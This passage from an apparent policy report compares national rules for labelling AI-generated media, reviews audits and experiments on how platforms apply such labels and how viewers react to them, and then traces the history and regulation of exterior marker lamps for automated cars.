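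In 2025 California moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data that a file contains in a widely adopted standard, and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to embed similar data in the pictures their devices take. Genuine photographs would then carry their own signal, which would gradually make unmarked pictures more suspect.

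India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amended rules cover realistic synthetic audio, video and still images, but not text. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic content. A draft from October 2025 would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a recording, but the final version sets no minimum size or duration.

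South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and mark its output. Realistic deepfakes must carry a disclosure that people can clearly recognize, though the rule is lighter for art. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough if the company also tells the user once in text or speech. A film-maker who merely uses an AI tool has no duty under the Act. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

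### Whether one label could satisfy several laws

| Rules | Common symbol | Who has to act | Visible or audible label | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fixed words and an optional audio rhythm | AI services, platforms and users | Required if content could mislead | Metadata required, watermark encouraged |
| EU | Optional icon | Providers and professional users | Required for deep fakes and some text | Required; the code specifies metadata and a watermark |
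| California | None | Large providers, later platforms and camera makers | Optional for the user | Required |
| India | None | AI services and platforms | Required | Required where feasible |
| South Korea | None | Companies offering generative AI | Required for deep fakes | Accepted for other content, with a notice |

Only China requires everyone to use the same words. The EU's symbol is optional, and the other three require labels but leave the design to companies.

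A single visible label could probably satisfy all five. On a picture 1,000 pixels high and 1,500 wide, it might show "AI" beside the Chinese characters for "generated", at least 50 pixels tall and in a clear corner. The EU icon alone would not meet China's rules, because its second word is in English. A single file could also hold California's four items in a Content Credentials record, China's own metadata fields and an invisible watermark for Europe. Platforms would still have to perform the checks that China and India require of them.

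People in some places may not recognize a label that complies everywhere. Even within the EU, the code allows the abbreviation to be in another language where national law requires it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS has published a set of icons in Slovene, which abbreviates AI as "UI". Someone who has learned to look for "AI" may not understand a badge that reads "UI".

### AI-assisted or AI-generated

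All these rules have to distinguish using AI as a tool from letting it make the content. In 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to pictures whose metadata mentioned AI tools. Photographers complained that even a small retouch in Photoshop triggered the label, and within weeks Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which avoided the complaint by giving viewers less information.

According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the EU experts' first draft, in December 2025, classed content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted"; the second category included both replacing a face and adjusting colours that changed a person's skin tone. The second draft, in March 2026, dropped the classification, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The optional words on the icons still use it.

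Supporters of distinguishing AI-edited pictures from AI-generated ones argue that viewers want to know whether a scene took place, and that a picture an illustrator spent days on should not carry the same label as one generated from a single sentence. But the share of a picture that AI has changed is a poor measure of how misleading it is. Removing a gun from a man's hand can mislead viewers even though it alters very few pixels, while an AI-made background behind a real car may deceive nobody.

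In its final guidelines, the European Commission instead considers whether a change affects meaning. It exempts "standard editing" and minor alterations from machine-readable marking, but its examples show that exempt and non-exempt changes can differ only slightly.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and lightly polishing style | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
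| Translating a text | Summarizing a text |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Removing dust spots or red eyes | Removing a person or object in a way that changes the meaning |

This test works well for an editor who knows the picture and its purpose, but less well for a provider, whose software has to add the mark automatically and can't reliably tell whether an object it erases is litter or evidence. A cautious provider will mark every edit. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 news photographs, AI has reduced the noise in 400 and changed the meaning of 10 others. If all 410 carry the mark, viewers need to worry about only 2.4% of the marked photographs. If providers mark too few edits, some of the 10 will pass as untouched.

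According to PayTechLaw, the "generated" icon is for content with no human-made elements or human editorial control apart from the prompt, and the "modified" icon is for existing human work that AI has altered. An AI-generated picture that an artist has extensively painted over fits neither description, so the plain "AI" icon is probably the safest choice for such a picture.

Deployers also have a financial reason to prefer "modified" to "generated", which suggests that no human author was involved and could weaken a claim to copyright. PPC Land cites an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird that gives this as a possible reason why the Commission left the words optional. A publisher with a borderline picture can therefore choose "modified" to protect its rights, or omit the word, although the user tests showed that the word makes the icon clear.

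## Whether AI content labels are applied and understood, 2020 to 2026

Viewers depend on platforms to find the hidden marks and display a label, so several groups have tested large platforms by posting AI-made pictures and videos and counting the labels that appeared.

### Counting labels on test posts

In a test in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that covers digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

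The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a smaller test with one video from OpenAI's Sora. All eight platforms removed the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which viewers had to click to open the description to see. The disclosure called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a second round in March 2026. In September, seven weeks after the EU's labelling duties began, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

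| Test | Date | What the testers posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; the best, Pinterest, reached 55% |
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform of the eight |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
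| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41%; 61% overall |

The testers used different tools and platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% is only a rough guide. Instagram does seem to have improved, though. It labelled 15 of 105 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March, and all five files from those companies in September.

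Posts by other people are a harder test for platforms than files that testers upload with the marks intact. At the end of August, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms and examined 500 by eye. They had found 400 of the 500 by searching for words connected with public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants". These 400 included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's label. Deepfakes made up about 11% of the 400 posts and, by the coverage formula, about 8% of the unlabelled ones, so viewers could infer very little from a missing label.

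The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Many of the posts also appeared before the EU's duties took effect, and providers had until December to mark the output of existing systems. None of these audits covers China's domestic platforms, which have had to check uploads since September 2025.

Advertisers may disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company's detector flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11 of the Facebook and Instagram ad files it checked from 509 brands, and two of the flagged files disclosed AI use. The company gains from alarming results, and its detector will have made mistakes. But even if half of the flagged files were false alarms, the disclosure rate among the rest would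 be about 0.1%.

The upload tests used only AI-made content, so they measured how much of it platforms labelled, but not how often platforms wrongly labelled human-made work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found 13 platforms that say they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal if their human-made work was labelled as AI.

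### Where the labels go missing

Some files never carry a machine-readable mark. In October 2025 the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo. In September 2026 a picture and a video from the company Luma had only a visible logo.

In other cases the file carries a mark, but the platform looks for a different one. *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, identified this problem in Indicator's March test. Meta put a plain metadata tag on its pictures, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a signed C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read only the plain tag, and LinkedIn only the signed record. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the more complex records that Google used. Each company was still following a published standard.

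The September results show a similar pattern when sorted by the mark in each file.

| Mark in the file | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | 38 | 28 |
| Plain metadata tag (Meta) | 3 | 2 |
| "AIGC" field, the format in China's standard (Kling and HappyHorse) | 11 | 4 |
| Visible logo only (Luma) | 7 | 2 |

The groups are small, but files that followed the Chinese standard seem to have lost much of their signal on platforms built around C2PA. A company that sells a generator worldwide would do better to embed both kinds of signal.

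A platform can also detect a mark but tell viewers little about it. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that some platforms use the data internally without displaying it. In the August sample, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

Most platforms strip the metadata when they process an upload, so anyone who downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere passes on a file without that metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the signals Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect tended to survive, which supports the EU code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file for the next platform to read.

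### What people take the words to mean

Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a test of label wording with more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Researchers gave each person one of nine terms and asked whether it applied to each of 20 kinds of content.

| What people associated the term with | Terms |
|---|---|
| Content made with AI | "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated" |
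| Misleading content, whether or not AI made it | "Deepfake", "manipulated" |
| Neither, at all closely | "Edited", "synthetic", "not real" |

Adding "AI" before "manipulated" changed what people thought the label was about. Translation can also change a label's meaning. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation.

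These results support the use of "AI" on China's labels and the EU's icons. The EU's own user tests, which favoured adding a second word to the icon, are consistent with these results. YouTube's "altered or synthetic" looks like a worse choice.

People can correctly read a label as "made by AI" and still misjudge how much AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that participants assumed AI had written the whole piece with no human involved. For this reason, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, wants labels to show the degree of AI involvement. But someone scrolling through a feed may have only a second or two for each post, and finer categories would be harder to learn than the single word "AI".

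Viewers are also poor judges of how complete the labelling is. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed one group of people posts in which all the AI-made images and no others were labelled. Asked afterwards, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have suggested these errors to them, but people who can't tell perfect labelling from incomplete labelling can hardly adjust their trust to the actual coverage.

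### Belief, sharing and persuasion

Labels on AI-made pictures usually make people somewhat less likely to think the scene took place. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of which had AI-made images (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). An "AI-generated" label lowered people's rating of whether the event had happened by 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect, but its small print also mentioned AI, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the two messages.

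*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier American experiment in which the label "AI-generated" had about half that effect (0.14 standard deviations), while "Manipulated" had an effect of 0.27. All the pictures were misleading, so the experiment could not show how labels affect true posts.

Later experiments found that labels also lowered belief in true posts. In two experiments with 4,976 British and American participants, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found the same for political posts with AI-made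 images. A study covered in The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* found that labels raised the credibility of misinformation and reduced trust in correct science.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States, showing them 24 posts that each paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image. This design separated the truth of the claim from the origin of the image. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw a set with a third of the posts mislabelled.

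| Claim | Image | Belief in the claim among people who saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-made | Lower |
| True | AI-made | Lower |
| False | Human-made | Higher |
| True | Human-made | No clear change |

The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, lowering their score on a standard measure, where zero means guessing, from 0.47 to 0.41. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

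Other experiments found that labels had little or no effect. *It Works When It Works* found that labels convinced people that AI had made a political image but did not change whether they believed it or intended to engage with it. Li and Yang's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* found that labels on articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or sharing. The Dais' Canadian survey, *Human or AI*, found that small labels made no meaningful difference to trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label that hid the content until the viewer dismissed it had a clear effect, and no social media platform uses one.

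Labels have the least effect on arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying student athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether readers thought an AI had written them, thought a human expert had, or were told nothing about who wrote them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, that the label made an article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy it discussed.

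This difference makes sense because readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, and people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still found it persuasive. A photograph of a flood, however, is evidence only if a camera took it there. Labels are therefore most useful on realistic pictures and recordings of supposed events, which is roughly the EU's category of deep fakes.

### What people infer from a missing label

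In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false news headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people found unmarked headlines more believable, including false ones that nobody had checked. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. In the first experiment, as restated by Pawelczyk and colleagues on a 100-point scale, the warnings lowered belief in marked headlines by 3.2 points and raised belief in unmarked ones by 1.1. Adding a "verified" label to headlines that had passed a check removed the effect.

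Labelling some AI content can make unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the German experiment, people who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 1.9 points more authentic, about a fifth of the direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found this effect when only some content was labelled. The second experiment in *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change, apparently because two reactions cancelled out. Labels on some AI-made images made later unlabelled ones seem more genuine, but also made people more suspicious of everything.

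Some of this extra trust is justified. In the German experiment, six of the 12 images were AI-made and three of those six were labelled, so three of the nine unlabelled images were AI-made. Someone who knew this could have raised their confidence that an unlabelled image was genuine from 50% to 67% before looking at it. The participants, who didn't know this, raised their ratings by two points. The increase was larger for genuine photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points), although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

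People go wrong when they infer that a caption is true because a camera took the picture. An old photograph of a flood can circulate as if it were taken yesterday, and it will never carry an AI label. The most worrying of these results is therefore the higher belief in false claims with human-made images, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found in their survey.

A label's effect also depends on the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either people or AI. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content, so people who post there have a reason to avoid the label.

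### Whether patchy labels do more harm than good

The German results allow a rough calculation of the net effect of partial labelling. Suppose a feed contains 100 misleading AI-made pictures and platforms label 33 of them, the rate for deepfakes in the August sample. If each labelled picture loses 9.1 points of belief and each unlabelled one gains 1.9, the losses total about 300 points and the gains about 127, so labelling still reduces belief by about 173 points. But misleading posts that use genuine photographs also gain 1.9 points each, and about 91 of them would cancel that reduction. At 61% coverage, it would take about 253. The calculation assumes that the effects stay the same at any level of coverage and apply equally to misleading photographs, which nobody has shown.

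The calculation also treats all AI-made pictures alike, and critics of labelling can fairly object that this makes labels look better than they are. People who want to deceive will remove the marks, so labels end up mostly on harmless or honest content, which then loses credibility. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts received less engagement, which gives honest creators a reason to stop disclosing too. ITIF's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) argues that policymakers should build trust in digital content as a whole rather than single out AI.

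Supporters can reply that a new convention shouldn't be expected to work in its first months. After the Admiralty's 1848 order on steamers' lights, 16 years passed before more than 30 countries shared a code. Several rules that should raise coverage are only now taking effect, including the EU's marking duty for existing generators and California's duties for large platforms.

Viewers may also come to distrust labelled true posts less as AI illustrations become ordinary. Platforms could explain that the label describes how a picture was made, not whether its caption is true. They could also mark genuine photographs, as YouTube has begun to do with a "captured with a camera" notice. The 2020 result with "verified" labels suggests that this might reduce misplaced trust in unmarked content. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of those who saw AI labels would like them on real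 platforms.

Repeating both parts of the September audit in late 2027 would help to settle the argument. If platforms then labelled nearly all of the test uploads, and the share of deepfakes labelled in the risk-related searches had risen from 33% to perhaps 80%, the supporters would have been right to ask for time. If platforms labelled nearly all of the test uploads but still only about a third of the deepfakes, most of the gap would probably come from people who remove the marks, and waiting longer would not close it. The testers should also upload genuine photographs, because a platform can reach 80% by labelling too much.

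## A lamp for automated cars, 2011 to 2026

A lamp that shows whether a person or the software is driving has to switch each time control passes between them, and people outside the car have to be able to read it at a glance. A picture's label never has to change, because how the picture was made is fixed.

### From the "Bresbulb" to turquoise

In 2011, while Nevada was writing rules for automated driving, officials there debated whether such cars should carry an outside signal. Smith recalls that Bruce Breslow, who ran the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called the signal the "Bresbulb". The first standard came eight years later, when SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, issued J3134 on 31 May 2019. The standard was revised in December 2025. *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (SAE International, 2025) gives guidelines for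 how marker lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on and off. It is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it, and those that do still need permission from whoever regulates car lighting.

Regulators are wary of extra lamps. The US federal lighting standard bars extra lamps that impair the required ones, much as Rule 20 of the ships' code does. Mercedes-Benz got exemptions for its automated-driving lamps from California and Nevada at the end of 2023. In March 2025 the regional council in Stuttgart granted one for test cars anywhere in Germany, valid until July 2028. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) describes lamps in the front lights, rear lights and door mirrors that glow steadily while Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system, is on. Drive Pilot can drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a German motorway.

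Designers chose turquoise largely by elimination. White, red and amber are already used on every car, and blue is reserved for emergency vehicles in many countries. A green lamp might be mistaken for a signal to go. Mercedes-Benz also says that turquoise avoids confusion with traffic lights and emergency lighting, and that it is quick to spot.

Mercedes-Benz also cites studies in which turquoise did better than other colours on "physiological and psychological factors". Its announcement doesn't give the number of participants, the other colours tested, the size of the difference or who funded the studies. The company wants turquoise to become the standard colour, so its claim is weak evidence without those details.

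Academic research gives turquoise some support. In 2020 Debargha Dey and colleagues showed 400 people online a light band on the front of a yielding automated car, in five colours and three patterns of movement. Participants regarded cyan, which is close to turquoise, as neutral. That suits a lamp meant to show who is driving without seeming to signal stop or go. However, the researchers asked about a car's intention to yield, so the survey doesn't show that people connect the colour with software.

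### China's blue lamps

Chinese carmakers fitted such lamps in large numbers, but mostly to cars that could not drive themselves. Li Auto introduced a blue exterior lamp in 2022, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026), and others copied it. The lamp showed other road users that the car's driver assistance was on. *Global China Automotive Lighting Ambient Light System Research Report*, from the market research seller ASDReports, puts year-on-year growth in such lamps at 1,098% in the first half of 2025, presumably from a small base.

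Each company designed its own lamp. The lamps appeared on mirror housings, in tail-light clusters and on roofs, and their brightness varied. A column in the Chinese car magazine 汽车族杂志, *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标 谁在开车这件事终于说清楚了* (2026), complains that some lit up as soon as the driver put the car in gear, others only when navigation assistance started, and some stayed on after the driver had switched the car off.

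The lamps also became a small status symbol. A Beijing owner told the news site 环球网 that he sometimes counted three or four lamps around him at a red light, and that owners swapped tips on which roads the system handled best. Some drivers apparently believed that a lit lamp made the carmaker responsible for a crash. In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case confirming that someone who turns on driver assistance is still the driver.

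The national lighting standard, GB 4785-2019, allows white, red, yellow and amber lights on civilian vehicles and made no provision for any of these lamps. From 27 July 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology stopped accepting new passenger models with the blue lamp, through the 410th batch of its vehicle approvals. The public learned of the change two days later from a car blogger. TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights on newly certified vehicle* (2026) notes that the ban covers applications for new models, not cars already sold.

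#### The reasons given and the evidence for them

The national committee for car standards gave its reasons on 29 July, and industry figures added theirs.

| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| The lamps dazzle other drivers at night | The standards committee and a professor at Tongji University | No measurements of brightness or of drivers' vision |
| Some turn signals glow blue | Sixth Tone, in its account of the ban | Visible on the cars, but no figures on confusion or crashes |
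| Other drivers cut in or follow too closely | The standards committee and the head of a car brand | No counts of either behaviour |

The complaint about glare is plausible, because nobody had set a maximum brightness and eyes adapted to the dark are more sensitive to blue and blue-green light than to red. Limiting the intensity would fix the glare, but changing the colour from blue to turquoise won't by itself, because turquoise is blue-green too.

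The complaint about turn signals is the best supported, because anyone can check it by looking at a car. Many carmakers had put the blue lamp inside the turn signal housing, where drivers expect an amber light. It is unknown whether the blue light ever caused a collision by misleading someone.

The claim about cutting in has the least evidence but would matter most if true. Zeng Qinglin, general manager of the car brand Yijing, wrote that drivers who saw the lamp cut in deliberately because they assumed the system would brake, and that the sudden braking startled the people inside. If he is right, Chinese drivers had learned what the lamp meant and were taking advantage of it. Carmakers could use footage from their cars' cameras to compare how often other drivers cut in on the same model with the lamp on and off, but none has published such a comparison.

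Regulators did not need to prove any of the three. According to Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026), the committee held that carmakers should not use any exterior lamp the standard does not define.

#### Smith's warning

In an ordinary shopping mall in China, Smith photographed turquoise lamps on Level 2 cars from more than one manufacturer. If any car can show turquoise while a person is supposed to be driving, he argues, nobody can rely on the colour as J3134 intends. He wants regulators to check imports and modified cars as well as new ones.

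By that standard, almost all use of the lamps in China was false. More than 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 had Level 2 assistance, while the first Level 3 models were only on trial in certain areas. Apart from the lamps on some driverless taxis, nearly every lit lamp was on a car whose driver should have been watching the road. The carmakers could fairly reply that their lamps were accurate, since the lamps had only ever meant "assistance is on". Even so, two groups were using almost the same colour for states that require opposite behaviour from the driver.

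### What China would allow from 2028

On 20 October 2026 the ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785 that would make the lamp an official signal. Comments are open until 19 December, and the proposed start date is 1 January 2028. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, explains that cars with a Level 3 or higher system could carry blue-green lamps if the system meets GB 44721-2026. Cars without such a system could not have them. GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

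The draft, as reported in 界面新闻's *小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026) and 上海证券报's *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺* (2026), answers most of the complaints about the old lamps:

- All the marker lamps light together when the automated driving system starts and go out together when it stops.
- They stay off while the car is using only Level 2 assistance or less.
- The driver cannot switch them on or off by hand.
- A marker lamp may share a housing with a turn signal, but the two light sources need an interlock that controls which one shines.
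- On public roads, a car that is not driving itself may not light any lamp that the standard doesn't define.

Wang Yu, of an association of Chinese productivity centres, summed up the principle behind this as "lamp on, responsibility changes". He argued in 每日经济新闻's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026) that the lamp should show who is responsible, not advertise a feature. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would give the principle legal force. If a car broke a traffic rule while its automated driving system was on, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible unless it could prove that the system had nothing to do with the violation.

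The draft would leave two gaps. It seems to permit the lamps on Level 3 cars without requiring them, so an unlit car could still be driving itself. And the old blue lamps will stay on the road for years unless carmakers disable them, which the industry expects some to do by software update. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 Level 3 cars showing the new lamp and 9,000 older cars showing a similar one, only 10% of the lit lamps would correctly signal a car driving itself. The ministry would therefore do well to test before 2028 whether people can tell the new blue-green from the old blue at a distance.

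### The draft UN Regulation

The United Nations forum on vehicle rules has been working on a common lamp for longer. In October 2023, Germany and the carmakers' association OICA showed the forum's lighting group a test car with turquoise lamps in Geneva. The group received a first technical draft a year later. In April 2025, after Japan had presented a survey of drivers in four countries, the chair encouraged a task force to write a separate UN Regulation for the lamp. Japan wanted it ready by mid-2026, when the forum was due to finish its rules for automated driving systems. The forum finished those rules on time, as S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) reports, but the lamp regulation was not ready.

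#### Colour, brightness and angles

GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from the lighting industry's expert group, shows how the lamp stood in June. It had to be blue-green and at least 25 centimetres above the ground, and its intensity in candela (cd) had to stay within these limits:

| Lamp | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50–300 cd | 10–125 cd |
| Rear | 20–120 cd | 4–42 cd |

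The night limits are meant to prevent the kind of glare that people complained about in China. By day, people may not notice the lamp at all. The white daytime running lamps on the front of the same car must reach at least 400 cd, eight times the minimum for a front marker lamp, so a pedestrian in bright sunshine may see the white lights and miss the turquoise ones between them. Even the brightest marker lamp the draft allows is also too dim to replace a running lamp, as some carmakers would like it to.

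The angle from which the lamp should be visible depends on who needs to see it. UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025) records that in October 2025 France, Japan and the parts makers' association supported 360° visibility, so that pedestrians and other road users could see the lamp, as could the police. Japan's detailed proposal of September 2026 would require lamps at the front and rear and make side lamps optional. The front and rear lamps would have the same visibility angles as direction indicators, which under existing UN rules are 80° on the outer side and 45° on the inner side. The proposal would also ban flashing and require the marker lamp to turn off on whichever side the indicator is working.

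Lorries need another solution, because a trailer hides the lamps on the back of the cab. In November GTB suggested foldable reflective markers for heavy trailers, which would need no wiring and would fit any trailer. But if a driver takes over partway through a trip, the marker will keep showing that software is driving until someone folds it away.

#### From "mandatory" to "if fitted"

The June draft made front and rear lamps mandatory on automated cars, buses and lorries, with side lamps depending on the vehicle's length. By 7 September, GTB had a new draft that only set out how the lamps must work if a carmaker fits them. The new draft also said, tentatively, that the Regulation does not stop a country from banning the lamps.

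The retreat from mandatory lamps followed objections from the industry. In April the carmakers had given the lighting group a position paper, UNECE's *UN R48*, which did not ask for a mandate and pointed out that nobody had shown a net safety benefit on real roads. It also warned that people might attack marked cars, thieves might pick out driverless lorries, and others might fake the signal. A separate status report to the same session raised a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws.

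The lighting group discussed the draft between 20 and 23 October 2026 and did not adopt it. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the session, Japan wanted the text finished without delay. Japan, France and OICA agreed that it should cover trailers. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested asking the UN's road safety forum, which looks after the Vienna Convention. The colour was therefore still undecided after seven years of J3134 and two years of UN drafts. The chair told the task force to continue its work and prepare an official document for the next session.

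A later set of proposals from the task force's chair makes rear lamps mandatory again. The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. This respects national law, but officers could infer a human driver from an unlit lamp only in countries that require the lamps. If software drove a car from one of these countries into one that prohibits them, the lamps would go out at the border while the software was still driving.

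### How people treat a car they know is automated

Whether to mark these cars depends partly on how other people would use the information. In 2018 the economist Adam Millard-Ball made the most influential argument that they would abuse it, describing a street crossing as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where the law gives them priority, because a driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. An automated car is sober and programmed to avoid hitting people. Pedestrians who know this can walk out in front of it and make it wait.

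An example with invented numbers shows how the lamp could affect a pedestrian's decision to cross. Suppose that being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting for a car to pass. Stepping out is then worth it only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10,000. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000, automated cars fail to stop one time in 100,000, and one car in five is automated.

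| What the pedestrian sees | Chance that the car fails to stop | Expected cost of stepping out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any car, if none has a lamp | 8 in 10,000 | 8 | Wait |
| A lit lamp that is always accurate | 0.1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Step out |
| A lit lamp, but half of the lit cars have human drivers | 5 in 10,000 | 5 | Wait |

Without lamps, pedestrians can't tell which cars are cautious, so they avoid stepping out in front of any car. An accurate lamp identifies the cautious cars, and pedestrians can then step out in front of them. If human drivers use the lamp too, pedestrians have reason to wait again, because stepping out stops being worthwhile once more than about 9% of lit cars have human drivers. But a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the false lamps will still step out, and in the last row of the table faces about 50 times the risk they expect.

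The argument leaves out people's politeness, their reluctance to stand in front of a 1.5-tonne car, and the fines some cities impose for crossing illegally. Millard-Ball thought the result might be good for cities, because pedestrians would regain use of the streets.

In 2016, before any lamp for automated cars existed, Erik Coelingh, an engineer at Volvo, told *The Observer* that the company would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked. He was fairly sure that other drivers would otherwise challenge them, for example by braking hard in front of them. He also said that comparing marked and unmarked cars would make an interesting experiment.

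#### Hidden drivers and labelled cars

Several groups have since run versions of it. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University disguised a driver as an empty car seat and sent the car past a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Of the 67 people who encountered it, those who noticed generally reported seeing no driver, but they still crossed smoothly. They hesitated only when the car moved into the crosswalk as they were about to step out. The researchers were mainly testing the method, and a single car on a campus can't show how people would behave after many encounters.

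At Delft University of Technology, Ana Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) had 24 people stand beside a closed road while a car approached. In some runs the car carried "self-driving" signs and the person in the driving seat read a newspaper, while a passenger secretly steered with a joystick. Neither the smallest gap in which participants were willing to cross nor their stress differed significantly between the labelled car and an ordinary one, yet most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. With only 24 people the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

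Drivers in a simulator reacted similarly. Tanja Fuest and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (2020) tested 40 people in roadworks, a traffic jam and a lane change on a motorway, each with a marked and an unmarked automated car that kept strictly to the rules. The marking made no difference to the distance they kept, when they changed lanes or how annoying they found the car. The researchers suspected that people could recognize the car by its careful driving even without the marking, and warned that people might adapt after repeated encounters.

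Mercedes-Benz has tested the lamp in real traffic, using specially equipped cars in the United States and Germany. The company reports in *ADS Marker Lamps* that switching it on did not impede traffic or create unnecessary risk for others. This is the closest evidence available on the Chinese claim about cutting in, and it weighs against that claim. But Mercedes-Benz was testing its own product, and most drivers in those places did not know what the colour meant, whereas Chinese drivers had had four years to learn.

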